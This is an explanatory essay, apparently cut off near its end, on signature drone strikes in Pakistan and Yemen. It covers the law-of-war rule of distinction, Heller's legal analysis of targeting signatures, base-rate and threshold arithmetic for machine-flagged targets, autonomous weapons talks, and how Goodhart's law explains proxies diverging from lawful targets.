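# Signature Strikes and Proxy Targets: How a Strike Can Meet Its Criteria and Still Hit Civilians

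## What a signature strike is, and what the rule of distinction requires

A signature strike is a military attack on people whose identities the attacker does not know. The attacker targets them because something observable about them, such as their movements, company or phone use, matches a pattern, or signature, that analysts associate with fighters. A personality strike, by contrast, targets a named person whom officials have judged in advance to be a lawful target. The United States made signature strikes a large part of its drone campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen after 2008, and armed forces and intelligence agencies have since begun using machine learning to help derive such patterns from phone records. Civilians can also match these patterns, even though the law of war protects them from attack.

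In a hypothetical case, the written criteria for a strike in a desert province describe a group of adult men, most of them armed, travelling together by pick-up truck through a district where al-Qaeda operates. A drone crew watches six men for several hours and finds that they meet every criterion, and a commander approves the attack. The six turn out to be guards whom a local tribe pays to protect its wells. Although nobody misread the video or skipped a step, the men killed were civilians.

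The list in this example is the criterion, the stated test that people must meet before officials approve them as targets. The rule is the legal standard that the list is supposed to serve, and it permits targeting the men only if they belonged to an armed group or were taking part in the fighting. A camera can record rifles and trucks but not membership of an armed group, so the rifles and trucks become a proxy, something measurable that stands in for something important that nobody can measure directly.

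A real strike in Yemen came close to the example. On 8 March 2018 a drone destroyed a pick-up truck in Al Jawf governorate and killed the six people inside, including a 15-year-old boy. The Yemeni human rights group Mwatana, in *Drone Attacks by U.S. Forces*, found no credible sign that any of them belonged to an extremist group. They were carrying weapons, as men in Yemen's tribal areas commonly do. Two of them, including the boy, had enlisted as border guards in the army of the US-backed Yemeni government. US Central Command confirmed an attack in Al Jawf that day but gave no details of the intended target, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was a signature strike. The Defense Department reported that it had killed no civilians in Yemen in 2018.

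A former participant in the drone programme told the Associated Press, for *The Hidden Toll of American Drones in Yemen* (2018), that crews have a list of characteristics and that a person who shows a number of them can become a target. The same investigation found that at least 30 of the people killed by drones in Yemen that year, about a third of the total, probably did not belong to al-Qaeda. Two of them were a 70-year-old man and a younger relative who had just come back from mediating a local dispute. Such mediation draws large groups of tribesmen, many with guns.

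### The American campaign in Pakistan and Yemen

The first known US drone strike in Pakistan, in June 2004, killed the militant Nek Mohammed, whom the CIA had agreed to kill by name. For some years afterwards, operators had to confirm the identity of a suspected militant leader before they attacked. President George W. Bush's advisers relaxed that requirement early in 2008, according to New York Times reporting quoted by the blog Geographical Imaginations. Operators could now strike a convoy with the characteristics of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run if they judged the risk to civilians to be low. Barack Obama resisted at first. When the CIA's deputy director explained that the agency could see many military-age men with terrorist associations but did not necessarily know who they were, Obama replied, "That's not good enough for me." He nonetheless let the practice continue in Pakistan,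 and in April 2012 he authorised it in Yemen.

The government has not published its list of signatures, but ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collects remarks in which officials described some of them in passing. Dennis Blair, a former Director of National Intelligence, spoke of armed men getting into pick-up trucks and heading for the Afghan border. Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, gave the definition as "a male between the ages of 20 and 40." Blair's example involves conduct with some connection to fighting, while Munter's definition, applied literally, would cover a large part of the male population.

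The fullest public count of the deaths comes from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom that monitored the strikes from 2010 to 2019. The monitoring group Airwars then took over the work and keeps the Bureau's final totals in *Strikes in Pakistan* and *Strikes in Yemen*.

| | Strikes (minimum) | People killed | Civilians killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 430 | 2,515–4,026 | 424–969 | 172–207 |
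| Yemen | 329 | 1,020–1,384 | 174–225 | 44–50 |

These totals include both personality and signature strikes. In *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2013) attributed the vast majority to signature strikes. He relied partly on a Reuters report that only 8% of some 500 militants killed between 2008 and 2010 were senior or mid-level figures whose identities the CIA could have known beforehand. This evidence is indirect, because the CIA could know a junior fighter's name or kill a senior one without knowing it. An American official said in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many wanted terrorists as personality strikes.

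Official figures for civilian deaths are far lower than the Bureau's. The US government counted between 64 and 116 non-combatants killed in 473 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya from 2009 to 2015. The Bureau counted between 380 and 801 for the same strikes, as Truthout reported in *Obama Drone Casualty Numbers a Fraction of Those Recorded by the Bureau*. One possible reason is the government's counting method. It treated all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths, according to several administration officials cited in a New York Times passage that Opinio Juris reproduced in *Signature Strikes* (2012). The government denied in 2016 that it classed every military-age man near a target as a combatant.

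The independent counts also have weaknesses. Muhammad Idrees Ahmad, a lecturer in journalism, found that reports of strikes in the New York Times and the Guardian in the first quarter of 2010 relied mostly on anonymous officials. Two widely cited American databases drew their totals from such first reports, and Ahmad argues in *The Magical Realism of Body Counts* that this led them to seriously undercount civilians. Totals also depend heavily on method. For Yemen, the later estimate in Airwars' *US Forces in Yemen* is 443 to 642 civilian deaths, more than double the Bureau's, while US forces have confirmed 13.

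The Bureau of Investigative Journalism also tried to identify the dead, and by October 2014 it had names for 704 of the 2,379 people it then counted as killed in Pakistan. Sources described 295 of the 704 as members of some armed group and 84 as members of al-Qaeda. Only 111, about 5% of all the dead, were described anywhere as senior commanders. The New America Foundation's estimate was 2%. The Bureau's *Only 4% of drone victims in Pakistan named as al Qaeda members* (2014) contrasts these figures with Secretary of State John Kerry's claim that the United States fired only at "confirmed terrorist targets at the highest level."

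The figures are hard to reconcile with Kerry's claim. They do not show how many of the dead were civilians, because an ordinary fighter is as lawful a target as a commander. But they mean that for seven in ten of the dead, nobody outside the government can compare the decision to strike with the person it killed. The CIA often could not make that comparison either. Leaked agency records covering parts of 2006 to 2011 list hundreds of the dead only as Afghan or Pakistani fighters, or as "unknown."

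A strike on a named target can also hit the wrong person. In September 2010 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan announced that it had killed Muhammad Amin, a Taliban official in Takhar province. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network investigated and concluded that the dead man was Zabet Amanullah, an election agent, who died along with nine other campaign workers. The special forces had been following a phone. "We were not tracking the names," one source told Clark, "we were targeting the telephones." The force maintained that it had hit the right man. On Clark's account, this was a personality strike in which the force used a phone as a proxy for its target and killed someone else.

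### The treaty rules

The law that governs a strike depends on whether there is an armed conflict where it takes place. Blank (2023), in *Analyzing the Legality and Effectiveness of U.S. Targeted Killing*, notes that the United States has justified its strikes both as acts of war and as self-defence outside any war, and many lawyers dispute one or both grounds. Outside armed conflict, human rights law applies and permits killing in far fewer circumstances. Within armed conflict, the main written source is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. It covers wars between states, so it does not cover a campaign against al-Qaeda. But states and courts accept its core targeting rules as customary law, the unwritten law that arises from the general practice of states, and apply them to conflicts with armed groups too.

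Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 50(1) defines civilians as everyone outside the armed forces and requires an attacker to treat people as civilians when their status is in doubt. It does not specify how much doubt is enough. The counting method that the New York Times reported would have reversed this presumption of civilian status, though only for classifying people already dead.

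Article 51(3) protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities." Under article 52(2), an object may be attacked only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time." A building does not qualify merely because it was a barracks ten years ago. Article 52(3) adds a presumption that places such as homes and schools are not in military use.

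Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. This is a duty of effort, so a commander can fulfil it and still kill a civilian by mistake. Whether such a mistake is ever a crime is a separate question. A completed list of criteria does not show that the commander did everything feasible. In the case of the tribal guards, a call to an allied officer who knew the district might have been feasible, but the list did not require one.

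The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind it. It accepts as customary law the duty to distinguish, the ban on attacking civilians as such, and a duty to take feasible precautions, which is a looser formula than the one in article 57. It also accepts the definition of a military objective, but reads it to include things that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil that an armed group sells to pay for its operations. It supports the principle behind article 51(3) on direct participation, but denies that the exact wording is custom. In its *Law of War Manual*, the Defense Department long rejected the view that custom requires a presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt, but in a July 2023 revision it instructed commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

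A different rule, proportionality, covers civilians whom the attacker does not aim at. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) forbid an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. If a missile hits a fighter's car and kills a shopkeeper in the shop beside it, the shopkeeper's death is incidental, and some such deaths are lawful. The tribal guards were the object of the attack, so their deaths were not incidental, and no military advantage could have made it lawful to target civilians. An attacker who mistakes a civilian for a fighter will also get the proportionality calculation wrong, by counting the death as part of the military advantage.

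### Fighters without uniforms

In a war between regular armies, uniforms are the main way to tell combatants from civilians, and article 44(3) obliges combatants to distinguish themselves while they attack or prepare to attack. Members of the armed groups in Pakistan's tribal areas and in Yemen rarely do so. They live among civilians and dress like them, in places where many civilians carry rifles.

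Sometimes people's conduct is enough to make them lawful targets. On 28 September 2016, US forces in Galcayo, Somalia, killed ten armed men who had attacked a partner force's patrol. The Americans believed the men belonged to al-Shabaab, but U.S. Africa Command (2016) later determined that they were local militia. It still judged the strike lawful because the men had opened fire on the patrol. This was a defensive strike, not a signature strike, but it is a useful contrast to the case of the tribal guards. If the command's account is accurate, US forces could lawfully attack the men despite misidentifying them.

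Most cases are less clear, and the treaty does not define "direct part in hostilities". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, published its interpretation in 2009. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) sets three conditions for an act to count. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly. And its objective purpose, whatever the person's state of mind, must be to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other. Laying a roadside bomb meets all three conditions, but selling food to the man who lays it does not. A civilian loses protection from attack while preparing such an act, carrying it out and returning from it, and regains protection afterwards.

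That rule would give odd results if applied to full-time guerrillas. They could attack at night and be immune from attack the next morning, while the soldiers they fight would be lawful targets at all times. The ICRC therefore treats a person whose lasting role in an armed group involves taking a direct part in hostilities as a member of that group, not a civilian. It calls this role a "continuous combat function". *Combatant status*, by the casualty-recording organisation Every Casualty, likens it to membership of a national army. The enemy may attack such a person at any time while the membership lasts, even far from any fighting. Recruiters, financiers, propagandists, and people who buy or smuggle weapons do not have this function unless they also fight.

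Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts the ICRC's approach to membership with the US Defense Department's, which is broader. Under the US approach, anyone who belongs to a hostile armed group, formally or in practice, may be targeted even if their own role doesn't involve combat, much as an army cook may be. A smuggler whom the ICRC would class as a civilian can therefore be a lawful target under the US approach, and two lawyers who agree on every fact about that person could still disagree about whether the strike is lawful.

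Signature strikes depend heavily on this concept of membership. Men who are driving, eating or sitting in a meeting are often committing no hostile act, so an attack on them usually has to be justified by their function in an armed group. That function is defined by what they do over months, and a crew that does not know their names has to infer it from what it can see or intercept.

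## Which signatures can show that a person may be attacked

Kevin Jon Heller's 2013 article is the most detailed attempt to say which of these inferences the law permits. Heller identified at least 14 signatures that the United States appeared to use and applied two tests to each, both of which a strike must pass to be lawful. The first, legal adequacy, is whether a person who fits the signature is a lawful target. The second, evidentiary adequacy, is whether the attacker had enough evidence that the person fit it.

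A strike can pass one test and fail the other. Intelligence may establish beyond doubt that a man is thirty years old, but his age does not make him a lawful target. Firing a mortar would, but the crew watching the video may have mistaken a length of drainpipe for a mortar.

### Heller's sorting of the reported signatures

Five signatures passed the legal test: planning attacks, transporting weapons, handling explosives, and presence at an al-Qaeda compound or training camp. Planning an attack is direct participation in hostilities, so the planner is personally a lawful target. Heller justifies the other four starting from the object targeted. Weapons are military objectives, as are the truck that carries them and the place where someone stores explosives or builds bombs. An attacker may destroy these things, and Heller treats the death of a person transporting the weapons as permissible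 incidental harm.

Under this reasoning, the rule of proportionality applies again. A hired driver with a truckload of rockets may be a civilian, in which case the attacker has to weigh his death against the value of destroying the rockets, and may not target him when he walks home that evening. The ICRC's 2009 guidance supports this view of the driver, because it treats making and moving weapons as indirect participation unless the work is an integral part of a specific operation. The experts the ICRC consulted agreed that workers in an ammunition factory remain civilians, but disagreed about people who make improvised bombs, since a bomb-maker may give an armed group a capacity it would otherwise lack.

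Heller added two limits in a lecture summarised by the UCLA International Institute (2013). First, carrying a gun does not count as transporting weapons, since nearly all men in Yemen are armed. Second, a compound that mainly serves civilian purposes is a lawful target only while someone is using it for military ones. Both limits make the crew's task harder. From the air, six men in a pick-up with their own rifles can look much like an armed group's weapons shipment.

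Four signatures failed the legal test: being a male of military age in an area of known terrorist activity, consorting with known militants, travelling by truck in a group of armed men through territory al-Qaeda controls, and occupying a "suspicious" compound in such territory.

Age and location are not conduct, so they cannot amount to participation in hostilities. "Military age" also has no fixed limits. Munter's range was 20 to 40, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* reports that rules on biometric checks in parts of Afghanistan counted every male from 15 to 70 as being of fighting age. Heller called this signature a remnant of the Vietnam War. On Opinio Juris, he compared the reported American practice with the words of Lieutenant William Calley, whose orders led to the My Lai massacre and who challenged others to prove that the dead were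 not all Viet Cong.

On Heller's analysis, associating with militants does not make a person a lawful target, and neither does the sympathy or even collaboration it may suggest. A landlord, a cousin or a tribal mediator may meet militants regularly. Armed men in trucks are so common in Yemen that seeing them establishes nothing about their role, and suspicion alone does not make a building a military objective.

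Heller's article classes the signatures based on age, the company a person keeps and armed travel as legally inadequate, while the UCLA summary describes them as failures of evidence. The article's abstract, in Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes*, separates strikes that violate the principle of distinction as a matter of law from those that need evidence the United States is unlikely to have. The difference matters in practice because longer surveillance can make up for a shortage of evidence but cannot make a man's age a legal ground for killing him.

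Heller's verdict on the remaining signatures depends on the circumstances. "Facilitating" terrorist activity is the vaguest of them, and the label alone does not show that a person may be attacked. It could mean gathering military intelligence in enemy territory, guiding an armed group or supplying ammunition during fighting, all of which Heller accepts as direct participation. It could also mean recruitment, propaganda, fundraising, or giving fighters food and lodging, which help to sustain a war but do not remove a civilian's protection from attack.

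Armed men travelling towards a conflict are lawful targets even before they arrive if there is evidence that they are going there for a specific hostile purpose. A "rest area" is a military objective if it is a barracks, but not if it is a family's house where fighters occasionally sleep. Trainees found away from the camp are a difficult case. Heller would require evidence that they are more than reservists, such as proof that they were training for a particular operation or had fought before. He was also unsure whether people who run training camps may be attacked. The ICRC lists trainers among the supporters of an armed group who normally remain civilians.

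More of these signatures would pass under the broader American view of membership. In *Gherebi v. Obama* (2009), a case about detention, a US federal court said that the government could detain, as part of the enemy's armed forces, an al-Qaeda member tasked with housing, feeding or transporting fighters, but not a doctor or cleric who had no role in the chain of command. If the same test governs targeting, several kinds of facilitation that Heller rejected become grounds for a strike. Choo (2025) argues that states' expanded use of the continuous combat function has produced "invisible" violations of distinction. This can happen when an attacker reclassifies a civilian as a fighter and so does not record the death as a civilian one.

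Heller's two tests are hard to satisfy together because the signatures that would show a person's status are mostly difficult to observe. A drone camera cannot record what a man is planning and will seldom show whether a trainee is preparing for a particular attack. Weapons shipments and bomb-making are partial exceptions, though a crew still has to interpret what it sees.

Heller thought analysts would need to follow a person over time and combine intercepted communications with reports from human sources to confirm that the person belonged to an armed group. He doubted that they often did. Most of the dead were low- or middle-ranking, so analysts were unlikely to have investigated them at such expense. The most controversial strikes also took place in parts of Yemen and of Pakistan's tribal areas where intercepts and informants were scarce. The Washington think tank CNAS (2013) cited Heller's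 lecture and similarly argued that it is difficult to establish even that people are involved in supporting a hostile group's infrastructure without several types of intelligence gathered over a long period.

This analysis assumes that the law of armed conflict applies, and Heller disputes that it governs every American signature strike. He concluded that human rights law would prohibit most of the strikes that the law of armed conflict permits, because they would arbitrarily deprive people of life. His article found some signature strikes lawful and many unlawful, and he expected progressives to dislike the first finding and conservatives the second.

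### The uniform as a signature

The law of war does not require an attacker to know a target's name. Jelena Pejic, a legal adviser at the ICRC, has pointed out that armed forces could seldom meet such a requirement in a real conflict. Soldiers in the Second World War fired at strangers because of the colour of their tunics and the shape of their helmets. Defenders of signature strikes can therefore argue that a uniform is itself a signature, a visible feature from which an attacker infers a person's status. On this view, most killing in conventional war relies on signatures, so anyone who objects to signatures as such is also objecting to war.

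The argument is stronger when the enemy refuses to wear uniforms. Forces fighting that enemy must then either rely on other signs or attack only people they catch fighting. The second policy would reward armed groups for hiding among civilians. Drone crews may also have better evidence than an infantryman, who sometimes sees only a silhouette for a few seconds. Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA when its signature strikes expanded in 2008, wrote in the New York Times in 2016 that the intelligence for them always had "multiple threads and deep history." Knowing a target's name doesn't always prevent error either, as the killing of Zabet Amanullah in Takhar suggests.

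This is a good answer to anyone who thinks attacking an unidentified person is inherently unlawful, but Heller doesn't hold that view. It also doesn't establish how reliable a particular sign has to be. A uniform is unusually reliable, largely because of the conventions and laws that surround it.

Armies issue uniforms partly so that others will recognise their soldiers. The Hague Regulations of 1907 required militias to wear a fixed distinctive emblem, recognisable at a distance, to have the rights of lawful belligerents. Civilians know what a uniform means and can avoid dressing like soldiers, but they do not know what a secret signature contains, so they cannot take care to avoid matching it. Publishing the signatures would not solve the problem, because fighters would also read them and change their habits.

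Soldiers know what a uniform signifies when they put it on, even if they were conscripted. Nobody chooses to be male and 25, and a herder who chooses to carry a rifle to deter thieves has not chosen to present himself as a fighter.

The most important difference between a uniform and other signatures is legal. Members of a state's armed forces, except medical and religious personnel, are combatants whatever they are doing, so a uniform is evidence of the status that makes its wearer a target. Other rules keep that evidence reliable. Soldiers who pose as civilians to kill commit the war crime of perfidy, and article 39 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking in the enemy's uniform. No such rule connects pick-up trucks or gatherings of men with membership of al-Qaeda, so the connection is only an analyst's generalisation, which may be wrong or out of date.

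Civilians keep their protection even when the fighters around them create this difficulty by discarding their uniforms. Defenders of signature strikes can fairly blame the fighters, but under Article 51(8) one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations towards civilians.

Analysts combine signs, and several weak ones may together make a strong case, depending on how much more often fighters show each sign than other people do. If 95% of the fighters in a district and 90% of the other men carry rifles, seeing a man with a rifle multiplies the odds that he is a fighter by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If 30% of fighters but only 1% of other men visit a certain weapons store at night, one visit multiplies the odds by 30. An analyst may multiply the factors for different signs only if the signs are independent both among fighters and among other men. Rifles, trucks and male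 companions tend to occur together in both groups, so matching a long list of such signs can still be weak evidence that a man is a fighter.

### How certain an attacker has to be

Even a good signature leaves some doubt, and Heller found no international standard for how much doubt an attacker may accept. If any doubt triggered the presumption of civilian status in article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, hardly any attack would be lawful. When Britain ratified the protocol, it said it understood the presumption to apply only where substantial doubt remained once the available information had been assessed. It added that the presumption did not override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

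The ICRC's guidance calls for as much certainty as the attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, but does not require the certainty needed for a criminal conviction. Relevant circumstances include the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation, and the harm that a mistake could do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people.

Lawyers often express this as the standard of the reasonable commander. An investigator asks what a reasonable officer would have concluded from the information available at the time, including anything that feasible checks would have revealed, but not what came to light afterwards. The standard allows for the fact that a patrol under fire may have to decide in seconds. Signature strikes usually involve less pressure. The suspects are often driving or eating, and the crew is in no danger and can keep watching, although waiting may mean losing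 the target, which is a real military disadvantage.

The number of people under attack also matters. Suppose a crew is 90% sure that each of six men is a lawful target, and its errors are independent. The chance that all six are lawful targets is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. More realistically, the six are either all fighters or all civilian guards, in which case there is a 10% chance that the strike will kill six civilians. The expected number of civilian deaths is 0.6 in both cases.

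The United States has at times adopted a stricter standard as policy. President Obama's guidance of May 2013, which covered strikes outside areas of active hostilities, required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not kill or injure non-combatants. Obama called this protection for civilians "the highest standard we can set." The standard did not prevent serious mistakes. In January 2015 a US drone strike in the border region of Afghanistan and Pakistan killed Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto, two aid workers whom al-Qaeda was holding hostage. Obama said that after hundreds of hours of surveillance, officials had believed the building was an al-Qaeda compound with no civilians present. They were right that it was an al-Qaeda compound, so in Heller's terms the signature was both legally adequate and true, but it did not show who else was inside.

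The Trump administration replaced Obama's guidance in 2017 and allowed officials to vary the standards by country. The New York Times reported in 2021 that some of the resulting rules still required near certainty that women and children would not be harmed, but only "reasonable certainty" for civilian men. These rules tolerated more doubt on the basis of sex and age, which Heller had rejected as grounds for attack.

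President Biden restored the stricter standard in October 2022. *Managing the Terrorism Threat with Drones* (2023) describes signature strikes as "largely phased out," but that description is now out of date. The second Trump administration relaxed the limits again early in 2025, and that September it began attacking boats in the Caribbean that it said were carrying drugs. After a Pentagon briefing in October, Representative Sara Jacobs said officials had told lawmakers that they did not need to identify the people on board before a strike. Many lawyers deny that these attacks are part of any armed conflict. If they are right, even correctly identifying everyone on board would not make the attacks lawful under the law of war.

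A president can change this kind of policy without a change in the law. The Law of War Manual, by contrast, sets out the Defense Department's view of what the law already requires. Its 2023 revision includes a presumption of protection but does not specify how strong the contrary information must be, and it does not adopt near certainty as a legal rule. Two officers could apply the manual in good faith and disagree about whether to attack the same six men in a truck.

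### Target profiles and the weapons talks

Some weapons apply a signature without a crew. A target profile is the set of sensor readings or data conditions that lead a weapon or targeting system to treat something as a target. An anti-personnel mine's profile is pressure above a certain level. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that can circle over an area while it searches, homes in on emissions from air-defence radars. The user decides where and when to release such a weapon but may not know exactly what it will strike. Using one resembles a signature strike, except that nobody compares the signature with the scene immediately before the attack.

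In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict those that target objects. It objected on ethical grounds to leaving life-and-death decisions to sensors and software, and it also argued from the rule of distinction. An air-defence radar is a military object by nature and normally remains one, whereas a person's status can change in seconds. Soldiers gain protection when they surrender or when wounds leave them unable to fight, and civilians who have taken part in hostilities regain it when they stop. The ICRC argued that a profile built from sensor readings cannot capture these conditions, because they depend on context and intention.

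The argument is weakest for surrender. Raised hands and white flags are public conventions, as uniforms are, and software could learn to recognise them. In 2022 Ukraine published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender to a drone, and some have done so, although human operators were watching the video. Injury is harder to recognise. An unconscious soldier gives no signal, and someone lying still may be wounded or taking aim.

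Participation is the hardest condition to capture, because much of the relevant evidence may not be visible at the scene. Better cameras and classifiers would help a weapon recognise a man laying a bomb, but they would not show that a man asleep in a house has served as a fighter for the past six months. A system that also used phone records or informants' reports would have more evidence, but it would depend on the quality of those sources and of the inferences drawn from them.

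Human crews cannot see a man's past either, as opponents of a ban point out, but that is also an objection to human signature strikes and little reason to extend the practice to machines. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do, partly because they don't need to shoot first to protect themselves. A robot could then wait for clearer evidence, which would help when the target is likely to do something revealing in view of its sensors.

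Another reply is that the user can restrict a crude profile to places with few civilians. If civilians left a front line months ago, nearly everyone still there is a combatant, and a weapon that recognises only human bodies will rarely select a civilian. The user is then relying mostly on knowledge of the area to distinguish fighters from civilians. That knowledge does not protect soldiers who are surrendering or wounded, and it helps little in a place like rural Yemen, where fighters and civilians live side by side.

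Governments have been discussing lethal autonomous weapon systems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty with 128 parties. A Group of Governmental Experts has drafted possible elements of an agreement. In March 2026 ThePrint reported that the draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" to ensure that the weapons comply with the law. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript.

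Despite that consensus, diplomats at the November 2026 conference in Geneva failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the discussions will continue until 2028. The general rules of distinction and precaution still apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty written for them prohibits target profiles of people.

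Even a treaty based on the current draft might leave many machine-made signatures unregulated. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A system that only recommends people for attack does not fit that description, even if the officer who approves its recommendations rarely rejects one.

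## How a criterion comes apart from the target it stands for

A criterion can fail to pick out lawful targets in at least five ways, whether a drone crew, an analyst or software applies it.

- The criterion names the wrong category. A list that looks for armed men will also pick out tribal guards.
- The category is right but rare, so errors swamp the hits. A test that wrongly flags only 1% of civilians will still flag thousands of them in a city of a million.
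- The thing tracked is not the person. A missile aimed at a commander's phone kills the cousin who borrowed it.
- The record is out of date. A target list still shows a house as a bomb workshop two years after the bomb-maker sold it to a family.
- Pressure on the measure makes it worse. A headquarters demands twice as many targets a week, and analysts meet the quota by accepting weaker evidence.

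These failures need different remedies. Longer surveillance may reveal who is carrying a phone or who now lives in a house, but it won't help when the criterion is based on the wrong category, such as "military-age male".

### Rare fighters and false alarms

Suppose a region has 1,000,000 inhabitants, of whom 1,000 are fighters. The base rate, the share of the searched population that belongs to the group the army is looking for, is 0.1%. A computer model scores everyone, and analysts flag the people who score above a threshold. With a loose threshold, they flag 80% of the fighters (a 20% miss rate) and 1% of the civilians (a 1% false alarm rate). Their list contains 800 fighters and 9,990 civilians, so its precision, the share of flagged people who are fighters, is 7.4%.

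The model nonetheless classifies about 99% of the population correctly, because it does not flag 989,010 of the civilians. A model that flagged nobody would be 99.9% accurate and would never find a fighter. The overall accuracy of such a system is therefore almost useless for judging how many people on its list are fighters.

With a strict threshold, analysts flag 40% of the fighters and 0.02% of the civilians.

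| | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 400 | about 200 | 67% |
| Loose threshold | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| People added by moving from strict to loose | 400 | about 9,790 | 3.9% |

The odds calculation used earlier for rifles and weapons stores gives the same results. Before anyone looks at the scores, the odds that a given inhabitant is a fighter are 1 to 999. Fighters are 80 times as likely as civilians to pass the loose threshold, which raises the odds to 80 to 999, or about 1 to 12. A person who passes it is still far more likely to be a civilian, even though a signal 80 times as common among fighters would be excellent evidence in most settings. Fighters are 2,000 times as likely as civilians to pass the strict threshold, which raises the odds to about 2 to 1.

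In the last row of the table, relaxing the threshold doubles the number of fighters on the list but adds more than 24 civilians for each additional fighter. As long as higher scores are better evidence, the people added by lowering a threshold will be worse targets, on average, than those already above it. Israeli intelligence officers have alleged that the Lavender system's threshold dropped as demand for targets rose.

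Precision also depends on which people analysts apply the model to. Suppose informants have already narrowed the search to 1,000 people, half of them fighters. The loose threshold would flag 400 fighters and five civilians, a precision of almost 99%. This is a reasonable argument for using such models as a second check on people whom other evidence already implicates. The argument holds only if that evidence is independent, and it does not support searching a whole population, as the NSA's SKYNET model did with Pakistani phone records.

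In a real war, nobody knows the base rate. If the region had 100 fighters instead of 1,000, the strict threshold would flag 40 of them along with the same 200 civilians, and its precision would fall from 67% to 17% with the same model.

### Goodhart's law

So far the example has assumed that the relation between scores and fighters stays fixed while the army uses it. Often it does not. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them in order to control something. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the more familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." ("Target" here means a goal, not someone under attack.)

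*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which a proxy can diverge from its goal, and these often occur together. In the basic model, a decision-maker cannot observe the true goal G but can observe a proxy M, and accepts every case in which M reaches some threshold c. In targeting, each case is a person, G is that person's actual involvement in the fighting, and M is the score or the number of matching signs.

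Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If M equals G plus a random error, choosing people with high scores also means choosing people with large errors. Suppose involvement and error both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero and the same spread. The best estimate of a person's involvement is then half the score, so someone who scores 4 has an expected involvement of 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, since an analyst can use Bayesian reasoning to work out how far to discount a high score. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable. Both are right, because discounting corrects the average, but the analyst can't use it to tell which of two men who score 4 is a courier for al-Qaeda and which is a travelling salesman.

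Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches unusual cases in which the criterion no longer has its usual relation to the target. A model might learn from ordinary phone records that couriers travel more and change SIM cards more often than their neighbours. The people who do both the most could be travelling phone dealers, a group too small to have had much effect on the model's training.

In the causal variant, the decision-maker's own action breaks the relation between the criterion and the target. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of windmills, which can alter the wind speeds that their builders relied on when choosing a site. A reader on Opinio Juris quoted an example from Vietnam in Colin Powell's memoir. When a helicopter crew spotted a man of military age who looked at all suspicious, the pilot would fire in front of him. If he moved, the crew took this as evidence of hostile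 intent and fired at him. Most people will run from gunfire whatever their intent, though flight might be evidence of hostility in a man who doesn't know that anyone is watching.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* recounts how a business rival of Haji Matin, a timber trader in Afghanistan's Korengal Valley, falsely told the Americans that Matin was a militant. They bombed his house, killing several of his relatives, and then took over one of his lumberyards as an outpost. Matin became a formidable insurgent leader, so acting on the false tip helped make it true. Fighters can also exploit a signature by giving their phones to other people. Paying for tips adds a further risk, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story that people in colonial India began breeding cobras when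 the British offered a reward for dead ones.

How much damage selection does depends on the kind of error in the proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between measure and goal, with long tails favouring the law. Intelligence data can plausibly contain rare but enormous errors. If a clerk attaches a commander's entire phone history to a midwife's name, she goes to the top of the list, and raising the threshold will not remove her.

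A quota for targets creates a different problem from a search for the highest scores. In the worked example, raising the threshold improved precision. But when a headquarters judges its analysts by how many targets they produce, the easiest way for them to produce more is to lower the threshold.

### Counting the dead as combatants

An army could discover most of these failures by checking afterwards whom it had killed, but the check is useless if it relies on the same assumption as the strike. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who alters test scores, which doesn't improve learning and makes the scores worthless as a measure of it. The reported American method of counting the dead could have had a similar effect, even if nobody intended to deceive.

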